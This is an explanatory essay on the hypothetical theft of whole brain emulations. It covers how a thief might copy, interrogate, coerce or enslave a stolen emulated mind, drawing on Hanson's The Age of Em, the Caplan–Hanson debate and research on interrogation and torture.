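# Theft of an Emulated Mind: Interrogation, Coercion and Lost Training

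## What is an emulated mind, and what does a thief gain by copying one?

Whole brain emulation is the idea of running a particular person's brain as software. The result would be an *emulation*, a computer model close enough to the real brain to behave as the person would, with the same memories and habits. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in some detail what a society full of emulations, which he calls "ems", might look like. One crime he expects there, stealing a mind by copying it, has no exact counterpart today. An em is a person, or at least something that behaves like one, but it is also data on a machine, so anyone who can read the data can copy it and run the copy elsewhere.

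For most of what a thief might want, the copy only needs to behave as the person would. The questions of whether the copy is conscious and whether it is the same person who was scanned matter most for deciding whom the thief wrongs.

### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers do this in animals. The *scan* destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a wiring diagram (a *connectome*) of which neurons connect to which. The *model* adds equations for when each neuron fires and how strong each connection is. The wiring alone leaves many of the numbers in these equations undetermined, so modellers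 also need recordings of brain activity, made while the animal is alive. To *run* the model, a computer steps through the equations, taking in real or simulated sights and sounds and producing movement or speech.

Hanson also expects the first human scans to be destructive. If the scan kills the biological person, the victim who remains free while the thief runs a stolen copy will usually be an em too. *Original* therefore means the person, biological or emulated, from whom the thief took the copy and who remains free.

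Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that gives the right outputs because it reproduces the brain's own internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that merely gives the right outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may capture the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. This difference matters a great deal to a thief who wants a banker's vault code, because an emulation of the banker can produce the real code, while a model trained on the banker's diary may invent a plausible one.

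By late 2026 researchers had completed rough versions of the three steps for a fly. In September an international consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the largest map of a whole brain so far. It has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Researchers have mapped only small pieces of bigger brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain, in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked just 104 of its neurons. Cost is one obstacle to mapping larger brains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity,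 that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to proofread them. Better software has since cut the cost of proofreading, though so far researchers have shown this only on small volumes.

Running the maps is even cruder than making them. In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed the first full emulation of a fly's brain in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper, and the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. The model's connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, as the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder notes in *Un experimento revolucionario*. The 2024 model is also simple. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*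 that every neuron gets identical settings, and that the strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. When hobbyists connected the new male fly map to video games that September, at least one commenter worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years. The mapping teams are aiming at small fish next, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and that seems a better guide to the pace. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Any account of the theft of a human mind must therefore argue from assumptions, with evidence only for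 the steps that have a counterpart today.

### One file, any number of captives

The state of a running emulation at any instant is a very long list of numbers that record which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how active each one is. A saved copy of that list is called a *snapshot*, and a computer can use it to restart the same mind from exactly that moment.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory for fairly simple models of a mouse brain at 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, a snapshot of an emulated human brain, with its 86 billion or so neurons, would take up between one and three petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and a 100-gigabit line could carry it in one to two and a half days. These figures are a lower bound, since a faithful model may well need far more detail. The microscope images used to build a human emulation would fill two zettabytes or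 more, around a million times as much, but a thief would not need them.

Copying is routine in Hanson's em world. Loading an em into blank hardware creates a new em with the same memories and mental habits, which then has its own experiences. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time, meaning time as the em experiences it. A twelve-hour working day would then produce at least 144 snapshots, and a thief would need only one, because each is a complete mind.

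Suppose a bank employs an emulated auditor, Ruth, and backs her up every evening. One night a thief copies the latest backup. Ruth goes on with her week, and the bank still has everything it had. Nobody calls the police, because no one is missing and there may be no sign of a break-in. The thief then starts a *captive copy* of Ruth, one run without her consent, on a strange machine. The last thing it remembers is the end of an ordinary working day, and it has no memory of an abduction because it never experienced one.

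This thief avoids the limits an ordinary kidnapper faces. A kidnapper has one victim, who must eat, may fall ill or escape, and whose absence sets off a search. If the kidnapper goes too far and the victim dies, there is no replacement. The thief can start another Ruth from the same file, or a thousand, so a mistake with one wastes only the time spent running it. This crime is also much harder to end. A kidnapper can let the victim go, and the family can see that the victim is home, but Ruth has no way to check whether a thief who hands over the file has kept another copy.

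The thief is worse off in one respect, because the snapshot stays as Ruth was on the night of the theft while Ruth herself goes on changing. She changes her passwords, hears about new cases, and may in time come to think differently about her employer. This growing difference between snapshot and original is called *drift*. The snapshot's value depends on how quickly the thing the thief wants goes out of date. A password may be useless within days, while an old scandal or Ruth's ability to spot a false invoice will stay useful for years.

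### What the possessor of a copy can do

Whoever runs a captive copy has five powers over it that no jailer has ever had in full. All five come from controlling the machine, so they require no understanding of how the brain works.

- *Pause.* The thief can stop the copy between one thought and the next. A captive Ruth that stops halfway through a sentence on Tuesday can finish the sentence in March, unaware of any gap, and in the meantime it costs nothing but storage.
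- *Reset.* The thief can return the copy to its snapshot, so that it remembers nothing since. If the copy catches the thief in a lie and refuses to say another word, the thief starts it again and leaves out the lie.
- *Duplicate.* One snapshot can run many times at once. Twenty Ruths can sit in twenty separate rooms, each hearing a different story about why it is there.
- *Change speed.* Hanson calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em. Such a copy lives through about eleven months in an eight-hour night, so the thief can set Ruth a job that would take her most of a year and collect it at breakfast.
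- *Control all it senses.* Everything the copy sees or hears reaches it through the machine. The thief can show it Ruth's own office, down to the coffee cup, with a note on the desk in which her manager asks for a file.

Resetting and duplicating are the strangest of these because together they let the thief learn from every conversation while the captive starts each one with no memory of the others. Normally, two people trying to outwit each other can both learn as they go.

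Control of the senses is harder to exploit than the other four. The technique would be common, since Hanson describes ems who agree to spend time occasionally in "sims", staged situations that they cannot at the time tell from reality. But he also thinks it would usually cost far too much to fill a virtual world with intelligent characters, so someone has to play Ruth's manager well enough to convince a person who has worked with him for years. And because staged tests are common in that world, ems in unusual situations suspect they are being tested and become especially loyal. If the manager suddenly asks for the vault code, the copy may conclude that the bank is testing it and refuse, so a thief would do better to stage an ordinary day.

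### Hanson's four fears and what they assume

Hanson discusses mind theft in the "Security" section of his chapter "Implementation". He writes in the chapter summary that most ems fear it as "a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments". Some ems let anyone copy and run them, so there is nothing to steal from them. In a later chapter, Hanson expects the crime to inspire "great moral outrage and charity efforts".

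These harms fall on different parties. Torture and slavery happen to the captive copy. Exposed secrets hurt the original and anyone who confided in them (in Ruth's case, the bank and its customers). The lost investment falls on whoever paid to train the mind and hoped to earn the money back from its copies. That could be an employer or what Hanson calls a *clan*, all the copies descended from one human. This loss is the least obvious of the four harms, because the theft leaves every legitimate copy where it was. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson comparing trained ems to valuable software, where erasing every copy might be a great loss but deleting one made a few hours ago is usually a small one. A thief who only copies a mind erases nothing, so if the owner loses money, it must be because somebody else can now sell the same skills.

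All four fears depend on Hanson's assumptions that computers can emulate brains and that ems are easy to copy. If a snapshot would restart only on the machine that made it, the thief would have to take the machine, Ruth would be missing, and the crime would be kidnapping again. The thief also needs hardware to run the copy. If that hardware is specialised, as Hanson expects, someone with only ordinary computers couldn't run a stolen snapshot.

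He assumes too that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. A patient thief with one captive could manage without this, so long as running a mind is affordable at all. The assumption matters once the thief is in a hurry or wants many captives. If one copy at human speed costs *c* per hour, then *n* copies at *s* times human speed for *t* hours cost

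*c* × *n* × *s* × *t*.

The product *n* × *s* × *t* is the total number of subjective hours the captives live through. The thief's budget fixes this total, but the thief can choose how to divide it. Money for 10,000 subjective hours can run one copy at ordinary speed for nearly fourteen months, a single kilo-em for ten hours, or 10,000 copies at ordinary speed for one hour each, if the thief can get enough machines at once. Higher speed gets the thief an answer sooner, but each subjective hour costs the same.

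Hanson also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities, which leaves plenty of work for ems. That forecast dates from 2016 and looks doubtful now. If it is wrong, a stolen em is worth less as a worker, and perhaps its training is worth less too, but any secrets it holds are worth as much as before.

The assumption that most shapes mind-theft is that nobody can do much to edit a mind. Because brains remain poorly understood, ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". Theft would still be possible without this limit, and it would be worse. A thief who could rewrite minds at will would remove Ruth's loyalty to the bank, and one who could read memories straight from the file would never have to wake the copy. Hanson does allow for a limited kind of mind-reading, in which one em puts areas of its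 brain into the same state as the matching areas of another's, but this reveals only what the other em is thinking at that moment. So a thief in Hanson's world has a file containing the bank's secrets but cannot look them up, and has to start the copy and get it to talk.

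## How could a thief get secrets out of a stolen copy?

Witham (1993), in *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, asked the readers of two mailing lists how anyone could stop "the bad guys" from copying an uploaded person and torturing information out of the copy. He let them assume that the defenders had strong cryptography and tamper-proof computers, and that nobody could decode memorised things from the stored file. He still found the question hard. A thief who can start the copy can talk to it without decoding the file.

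Suppose the thief wants a vault code from the captive copy of Ruth, the bank auditor. The thief can trick the copy into using the code, pressure it until it talks, or record its brain activity while it thinks about the code. These methods fail for different reasons, and a thief could combine them.

### A false setting

Tricking the copy requires the least from it. The thief can simulate Ruth's desk and her usual login screen, so that the copy wakes up and types her password as it normally would. It has no reason to lie, and fear doesn't impair its memory, because it doesn't know it has been stolen.

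A thief who controls the machine Ruth runs on can fake the identity checks that would otherwise expose a false manager. Hanson expects that ems can usually verify the identity of whoever they deal with, but verification is a calculation, and the thief's machine performs it unless Ruth can do it in her head. Hanson also expects ems to trust their own clan more than people today trust family or an identical twin. A thief without enough actors might therefore send in another Ruth, if one of the captive copies will cooperate.

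"White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, shows an interrogation of this sort. When a suspect named Joe refuses to speak, the police copy his mind and start the copy in a snowbound cabin, where it believes it has lived for five years with a man named Matt. Matt cooks Christmas dinner and tells shameful stories about himself until the copy responds with its own and confesses to killing, while the real Joe still says nothing. Hanson expects a milder practice in em courts, where he thinks archived copies could help establish what a person knew and intended.

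Canadian police have staged false worlds for living suspects in what they call "Mr Big" operations. Undercover officers befriended Nelson Hart, whom they suspected of drowning his two daughters, and recruited him into an invented criminal gang. They played out 63 scenes with him over about four months, at a cost of more than 400,000 Canadian dollars. Hart told the gang's "boss" that he had killed the girls. In *R v Hart* (2014) the Supreme Court of Canada excluded the confession, partly because Hart had a strong incentive to say what the boss wanted to hear.

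The staging made Hart talk, but it also gave him an incentive to tell one particular story. Ruth's copy has no such incentive at the login screen, so the password it types is very probably the one Ruth uses. Getting reliable answers is harder when the thief wants something that wouldn't come up on an ordinary day, such as the name of a client under secret investigation. Somebody then has to steer the conversation, and the copy may grow suspicious or give the answer that the scene seems to invite. The thief can remove the suspicion by resetting the copy, whereas the officers in Hart's case had no way to make him forget a blunder.

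### What pressure gets out of people

If trickery fails, the thief may turn to pain and fear. Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that torturing an uploaded mind need leave no direct physical evidence. All the evidence on whether torture produces the truth comes from ordinary humans.

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) covers 119 people whom the CIA held after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. They found that the CIA had used its "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding and up to 180 hours without sleep, on at least 39 detainees. Seven of the 39 produced no intelligence, and several others made things up, including about the threats the agency cared about most. The staff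 checked 20 of the successes that the CIA most often credited to these techniques. In some, the detainees' information had played no part, and in the rest, it either matched what the government already had from other sources or came from the detainee before the CIA used the techniques. CIA personnel repeatedly judged that the best method was to confront a detainee with facts the agency already knew.

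The study has weaknesses as evidence about which interrogation methods work. The staff interviewed no CIA officials, though they used interviews that the agency's inspector general had conducted. Six Republican members signed a dissent, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Minority Views* (2014), which they describe as a critique and not a separate investigation. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes the dissenters as saying that John Brennan called the study a "prosecutor's brief" before he became director of the CIA. The study also had no comparison group. The CIA usually began the harsh treatment as soon as a detainee arrived, so nobody can say what the same person would have told a patient questioner. Brennan said in December 2014 that the link between the techniques and any useful information detainees later gave was "unknowable".

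The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara gives a reason to expect torture to fail in *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015). Pain, terror and lack of sleep disturb the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which people need to recall things accurately, so torture damages the memory the torturer is trying to search. Some evidence comes from a much gentler experiment. In *Acute cortisone administration impairs retrieval of long-term declarative memory in humans*, De Quervain, Roozendaal and colleagues (2000) had volunteers learn a list of words and tested them the next day. Volunteers who took cortisone, which the body converts into the stress hormone cortisol, an hour before the test recalled fewer words than those who took a placebo. Forgetting a few words from a list is very different from forgetting one's own door code, and O'Mara's argument is probably strongest for detailed or half-remembered material.

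Research on police interviews suggests that suspects say more when interviewers build rapport. The psychologists Laurence and Emily Alison got access to British police recordings of interviews with terrorism suspects. Their team used more than 1,000 hours of footage to build a coding scheme called ORBIT (Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques), according to CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*. *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (Alison, Alison and colleagues, 2013) applied the scheme to 58 police interrogators. Suspects cooperated more and gave more information when interviewers listened and respected their right to choose. They gave less when interviewers were even slightly hostile or sarcastic. A later study, described in the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*, used 804 tapes of 75 suspects and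 scored interviewers on skills from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people make their own case for changing.

These are correlations, and a suspect who is ready to talk may make an interviewer perform better. The police also worked under British law, so even their harshest interviews were nothing like the CIA's. Outsiders also cannot recheck the secret tapes, as a reader objected in the comments on *The Science of Interrogation* (Schneier, 2017).

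According to the British Psychological Society, Jane Goodman-Delahunty's team asked interrogators and, separately, 30 detainees, most of them held on suspicion of terrorism, to recall one session in detail. One in five of the detainees described treatment that amounts to torture. Disclosure early in the session was 14 times more likely when the interrogator had tried to build rapport. That is a very large effect, but it rests on people's memories of emotionally charged events, and the two groups described different sessions.

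In 2021 a group of experts led by Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, turned this research and human rights law into guidance for police and other officials. Their *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, usually called the Méndez Principles, tell interviewers to build rapport, ask open questions and avoid coercion altogether. There is still little evidence about urgent cases, which defenders of torture usually raise. Researchers have only recently devised a rapport-based method for these cases, called Time-Critical Questioning.

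A thief could run the captive at a thousand times human speed, so urgency would matter less. But to build rapport, the thief would need an interrogator who runs just as fast, because a three-second sentence spoken at ordinary speed would seem to the captive to last 50 minutes.

### What a reset changes

Torture fails partly because a human captive has only one life and one memory. He may die, or suffer injuries that ruin his memory for good. He learns which threats are empty. He comes to hate his questioners, so a kind approach that might have worked on the first day no longer works on the thirtieth. A thief can undo all of this by resetting the copy to its snapshot.

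The thief can also run the comparison that the CIA never could, by starting two identical copies of Ruth, threatening one and treating the other kindly. If the second reveals more, the thief has learned something about Ruth herself, which is more useful than what the police studies show about suspects in general. That might persuade a thief who cares only about results to give up torture, but not one who enjoys cruelty.

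Resetting the copy doesn't remove every obstacle. Each copy still wants the pain to stop, and a plausible lie may stop it as quickly as the truth. Stress also impairs its recall under torture. An emulation without stress hormones might avoid this, but Hanson suggested in 1994 that models with faulty hormonal control of emotion would probably go mad or try to kill themselves, so a usable emulation would have something like a human stress response. Nor can a copy reveal a secret it doesn't know. If the bank never gave Ruth the vault code, the thief may torture a thousand copies of her before accepting that she doesn't have it.

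A thief would also struggle to make believable promises. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) analyses a torturer who cannot commit to stopping once the victim starts talking. The victim then has little reason to start, and in their model torture can become completely useless. A thief who can reset the copy is even less believable, because Ruth's copy knows, or soon works out, that he can start another Ruth whatever this one says. He also can't build a reputation for keeping his word, since each new captive wakes up not knowing how he treated the last.

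Interrogators who use sleep deprivation or isolation rely on effects that build up over days, and resetting the copy to the night of the theft erases those effects. If the thief resets Ruth after a week without sleep, she is well rested again and the week has been wasted. But the thief can save a new snapshot at any point. One captive could go through the 180 hours once, and the thief could then start a hundred copies from its exhausted state and ask each a different question. Wearing down one copy would take 180 subjective hours, compared with 18,000 for a hundred fresh copies. However, all hundred would begin exhausted, with the poor recall that O'Mara describes.

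Trust also builds up over time, and the thief can save it in the same way. Suppose a questioner spends three weeks winning over one copy of Ruth, then takes a snapshot of her. He can put a risky question to a hundred copies of this friendly Ruth without losing her friendship, because he can always go back to the snapshot. If the research on rapport carries over to ems, this is a better use of the thief's money than the exhausted copy. It would also make him more dangerous than an ordinary torturer, because the method that works best on people would be the cheapest for him to repeat.

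Resetting can also mislead the thief. Suppose he suspects that the bank keeps its spare keys in Geneva, and resets the copy each time it names somewhere else. If the copy doesn't know where the keys are and, out of fear, picks at random among ten cities including Geneva, it will take about ten tries on average to name Geneva. The thief may then think his suspicion is confirmed, even though the copy was only guessing.

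### A hundred witnesses who share one memory

A thief could check for lies by questioning many copies separately and comparing their answers, as police do with ordinary suspects. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people one at a time about a lunch. Some pairs had eaten together, and others had only agreed to say they had. The liars' stories matched well enough on questions they might expect, but tended to diverge when interviewers asked for something unexpected, such as a drawing of the restaurant. Comparing these answers correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs as truthful or lying.

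The check should work less well on copies of one person. Two friends inventing a table plan will put the door in different places, but two copies of Ruth may both borrow the layout of the same café near her flat. If the thief starts the copies in exactly the same state with the same inputs, and the machine adds no randomness, they will tell the same lie word for word, so he has to vary the question or the setting to get any differences.

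Ordinary sampling statistics show how much this costs him. Suppose he asks *n* captives how much cash the vault holds on a Friday and averages their answers. Each answer misses the truth by some error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single error divided by *n*. If any two errors have a correlation of *c*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*c*. So the *n* captives tell him only as much as this number of independent witnesses would:

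*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

| Captives questioned | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between copies, *c*, is 0.9, a hundred copies count as about 1.1 independent witnesses, and another nine hundred add almost nothing. However many copies the thief runs, they cannot count as more than 1/*c* independent witnesses.

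Nobody knows what *c* would be for ems, and it would vary with the question. It should be lowest for lies that the copies improvise under pressure, because small differences between sessions can lead them to invent different answers. If forty copies name nineteen different towns, the thief can be fairly sure that most of them are guessing. For anything Ruth already remembered on the night of the theft, *c* will be close to 1. All forty copies will agree on a cover story she had rehearsed, just as they would agree on the truth. They will also agree on an honest mistake, such as a belief that the vault holds two million when a colleague moved half of it last week.

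A colleague's mind would help the thief far more than a thousandth copy of Ruth, because the colleague would have different false beliefs. A document, or any other information that did not come from Ruth, would also help far more than another copy. The CIA officers who favoured confronting detainees with known facts relied on such outside information. It lets the questioner catch a lie immediately, and a captive that sees this happen may decide that lying is pointless.

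### Secrets the thief can try, and secrets that go stale

A thief can check a password by trying it, without comparing the copies' answers, so only one copy has to tell the truth. If each copy has a chance *p* of giving up the real password, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2% and a hundred copies, that is about 87%. But copies that refuse for the same reason will tend to refuse together, so the real figure could be much nearer to 2%. The thief does better by varying the approach than by adding copies. False passwords also hinder the thief if the vault locks after three wrong attempts, because the thief must then choose which answers to try first.

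A plan is harder to test. If the bank intends to move its gold on the 14th, the thief cannot test a captive copy's answer before then, and acting on it may alert the bank that its plan has leaked. If the copies agree, he learns at most what Ruth believed on the night of the snapshot.

The original can also make a secret worthless by changing it. Suppose the bank replaces its vault code every 30 days and the theft falls at a random point in that cycle. The chance that the stolen code still works *d* days later is then 1 − *d*/30, which is two in three after ten days and zero after thirty. If the bank notices the theft, it will change the code at once. Otherwise, the thief can improve the odds by running the copy faster. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective month of questioning takes about 43 minutes.

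Changing a password helps less if the thief can guess the new one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied old accounts at a university that required regular password changes. Starting from a user's earlier password, they could break at least 41% of the later ones within seconds with unlimited guesses, and 17% of the accounts in about five guesses at a live login. Many people just change a digit. A thief with a copy of Ruth could ask it to choose a new password, which would be a much better clue than her last one. If the bank's computer generates the codes at random, the copy gives the thief no advantage.

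Some secrets cannot be changed, so the thief can take his time extracting them. Ruth cannot undo an affair, or alter the fact that a client told her he was ill. She may not remember everything that a patient questioner could draw out of the copy.

### Reading the brain without asking

The methods so far require the copy to say or do something, but a thief might instead look for the answer in its brain activity. Hanson describes a kind of mind-reading that puts areas of one em's brain into the same state as another's. This should work best between two very similar brains, so the ideal reader of a captive Ruth would be another Ruth. But she would be just as loyal to the bank, and the thief would have to persuade her to report what she saw. A stranger working for the thief would be more willing, but it is less clear that any area of the stranger's brain could take on Ruth's state with the same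 meaning.

Researchers today use statistics instead of a second brain. *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic et al., USENIX Security 2012) describes an experiment on 28 volunteers wearing a cheap gaming headset that measures electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers flashed digits, bank cards, maps and faces on a screen and looked for the P300, a small peak that appears about a third of a second after a person sees something that matters to them. The signal cut the researchers' uncertainty about the private facts by roughly 15 to 40% compared with random guessing. For a single digit of a PIN, that would be like narrowing ten possibilities to between four and seven.

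Implanted electrodes do much better. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had severe paralysis and tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. The volunteers silently imagined saying sentences, and a computer decoded the words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It got about 74% of the words right in the best case and slightly under half in the worst. The decoder could also pick up traces of numbers when volunteers counted coloured shapes on a screen, even though they hadn't been told to use inner speech. But when the researchers tested free thought with open-ended prompts, the output was mostly gibberish.

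A thief running an emulation would have better data than any of these researchers, because he could record every modelled neuron and replay the same moment as often as he liked. He would still have to train a decoder on brain activity recorded alongside words he already knew. Kunz's volunteers supplied this data willingly, but a captive Ruth might supply it unknowingly by talking during a normal day in the false office. Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech produces much the same patterns as attempted speech, only weaker, so a decoder trained on what the copy says aloud might also pick up some of what it says silently.

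This casts some doubt on Hanson's assumption that brains remain too poorly understood to search, because a decoder of this kind can work without a theory of how the brain stores a memory, given many examples and a question that brings the memory to mind. If the thief asks for the vault code, the copy may think of the number even as it refuses to say it. It might try to think of a song instead, but it would have to succeed every time, since the thief can ask again from the same snapshot. The decoder doesn't help with a secret that the copy never puts into words, such as a code that Ruth can type more easily than she can recite. To get that code, the thief would have to go back to the false office and give the copy a keypad to type it on.

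Even a perfect decoder would find only what Ruth believes. If she has the vault code wrong, the thief will read the wrong code.

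## How could a stolen copy be forced to work, or be held to ransom?

A thief can force a stolen copy to work even if it knows no secrets. Every copy of Ruth, for example, is as good an auditor as she is. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single upload might make millions more copies and use torture to put them all to work. A thief with no use for an auditor might instead threaten to hurt the copy unless Ruth or her family pays. A ransom demand puts pressure on people who are free and can refuse, unlike a copy being forced to work, who can't escape the machine.

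### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan argued with his colleague Hanson about em slavery in June and July 2016. Hanson had reasoned in his book that pain probably isn't much use in advanced jobs, because employers today almost never use it. In his first review, on the economics site Econlib, Caplan answered that employers avoid it because their workers would quit, which an em on somebody else's machine cannot do.

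Caplan then set out in five steps why he expected a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves". Most people wouldn't see ems as human, and neither would the law. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so anyone who put profit first could enslave them. Morals and law aside, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he doesn't know exactly what they can do. Copying lets him find out, because he can "create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel", and then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it does worse. Finally, this control would last because people would breed ems for docility, as they do farm animals. Caplan is cheerful about this because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

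A thief has already broken the law and needs nobody's approval, so only the two steps about information matter for him. Caplan explained them in a second post on Econlib (2016). An owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine in ten, so owners who don't know how much their slaves can produce do better to mix threats with rewards. Ems descend from a few well-known humans, so their owners would know how much they can produce, and Caplan calls these "ideal conditions for heavy use of negative incentives".

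The test works less well than he suggests because the copies are equally able, so any difference between their results is luck. Suppose the thief gives 36 copies of Ruth the same pile of invoices, threatens them all, and makes the best result the quota for every later copy. A new copy has a one in 37 chance of doing better than all of them, so it will miss the quota 36 times out of 37. The thief will be torturing captives for bad luck, and a captive who expects torture whatever she does has no reason to try. The thief could instead set the quota at the worst of the 36 results, which a new copy would miss only about one time in 37. But the more the results vary, the less work this safer quota gets out of her. If the copies checked between 95 and 110 invoices an hour, a quota of 95 loses the thief very little. If the task were to discover fraud, and the best copy found three schemes while the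 worst found none, the safer quota would be zero.

Hanson replied directly to the five steps in *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, but addressed only the first two. He points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned are volunteers who expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will. This may protect volunteers, but it doesn't help someone whose file has been stolen. He put off the question of productivity, but later that month, in *My Caplan Turing Test* on the same blog, he said that research on organisations finds it much harder to motivate workers and measure their performance than Caplan supposes. That only partly answers the test. Copying removes the problem of differences between workers, but good work in a complicated job is as hard to recognise as before.

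### What a captive could earn

Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from em slavery, though he accepts that it is possible. Ems are so easy to copy that competition would drive almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. An owner who paid no wages would still have to cover those costs.

Let *w* be what a free em's work sells for per subjective hour, *h* the cost of running an em for that hour, and *m* the cost of guarding, checking and punishing a captive. If the captive produces a fraction *q* of what a free em would, the thief makes

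*qw* − *h* − *m*

an hour. He breaks even when *q* = (*h* + *m*)/*w*.

| Price of the work, as a multiple of running cost | Output needed to break even, with no guarding cost | Output needed if guarding adds 20% to running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
| 20 | 5% | 6% |

Hanson is right that low wages protect ems, but only where wages are close to the cost of the hardware. At the low end of his range, work sells for 1.2 times what it costs to run an em, so a captive has to be as productive as a free worker just to cover the cost of guarding. At the top, where work sells for four times the running cost, a thief makes money even from a captive who works at a third of the normal rate.

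They protect a stolen expert least. In 1994 Hanson compared trained uploads to software, whose makers charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover their development costs. Suppose an em has spent thirty subjective years learning to design chips, and her work sells for twenty times her running cost. A thief who didn't pay for that training and gets only a tenth of her normal output still takes in twice what it costs to run her. By 2016 Hanson expected most wage premiums to disappear, so there may be few experts like her, although the price customers pay can include the cost of training even when the em's wage doesn't.

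The thief's difficulty is then selling the work. He can run as many chip designers as he has machines for, but if he sells the work of a million of them, the price will fall towards the running cost and he will be back in the top row of the table. He does best as a small, discreet producer. Hanson admits in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector where slavery is legal. A criminal who tried this would ruin his own market and probably raise suspicion about the source of the chips.

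American slavery is a rough comparison. According to Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*, a slave brought the owner the value of the work minus the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management, and competition pushed the purchase price up until it equalled the value of that future income. Buyers therefore earned an average return of only 8 to 10 percent. The mind thief pays no purchase price, so he keeps all of that income. It also doesn't matter to him whether slavery is efficient for the economy as a whole, which is the subject of much of Hanson's argument. Econlib notes that piracy is an obvious case of private gain without net benefit to the economy.

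### Which work can be compelled

According to Robin Hanson's review of the history on Overcoming Bias, owners used close control and frequent pain for rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs, and those with good chances to escape or sabotage the work, usually had more control over how they worked. They rarely suffered pain, and some kept part of what they earned and eventually bought their freedom. Hanson wrote this after what he calls a quick look at the literature. The blogger Bradley Hansen replied that the look had been too quick, and in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) he calls some of Hanson's statements "simply wrong".

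Caplan accepts that owners treated artisans better than field hands, but in a July 2016 Econlib post he attributes this to ignorance, because an owner couldn't easily tell how much a skilled craftsman was capable of. Hanson attributes it to the work, which goes badly when the worker is terrified or resentful. If Caplan is right, a thief who has tested Ruth's copies can be as brutal with her, an auditor, as with an oarsman. On Hanson's account, brutality would make her a worse auditor even after the testing. History can't settle the question, because slave owners couldn't compare how identical copies of a craftsman worked under different treatment.

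Caplan's best example of terror producing brilliant work is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists built a bomb quickly and expected to be shot if they failed. But they also had American designs that spies had obtained, and Stalin gave the leading scientists money, cars and country houses when they succeeded, so the example doesn't show how much the fear added. A reader of Caplan's July post on Econlib gave a counterexample. He had employed the same man first as a prisoner on release and later as a free worker. As a prisoner, the man got less done because he didn't dare to disagree, since any complaint could send him back to his cell. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how fear can harm skilled work, because employers pay experts partly to tell them when they are wrong.

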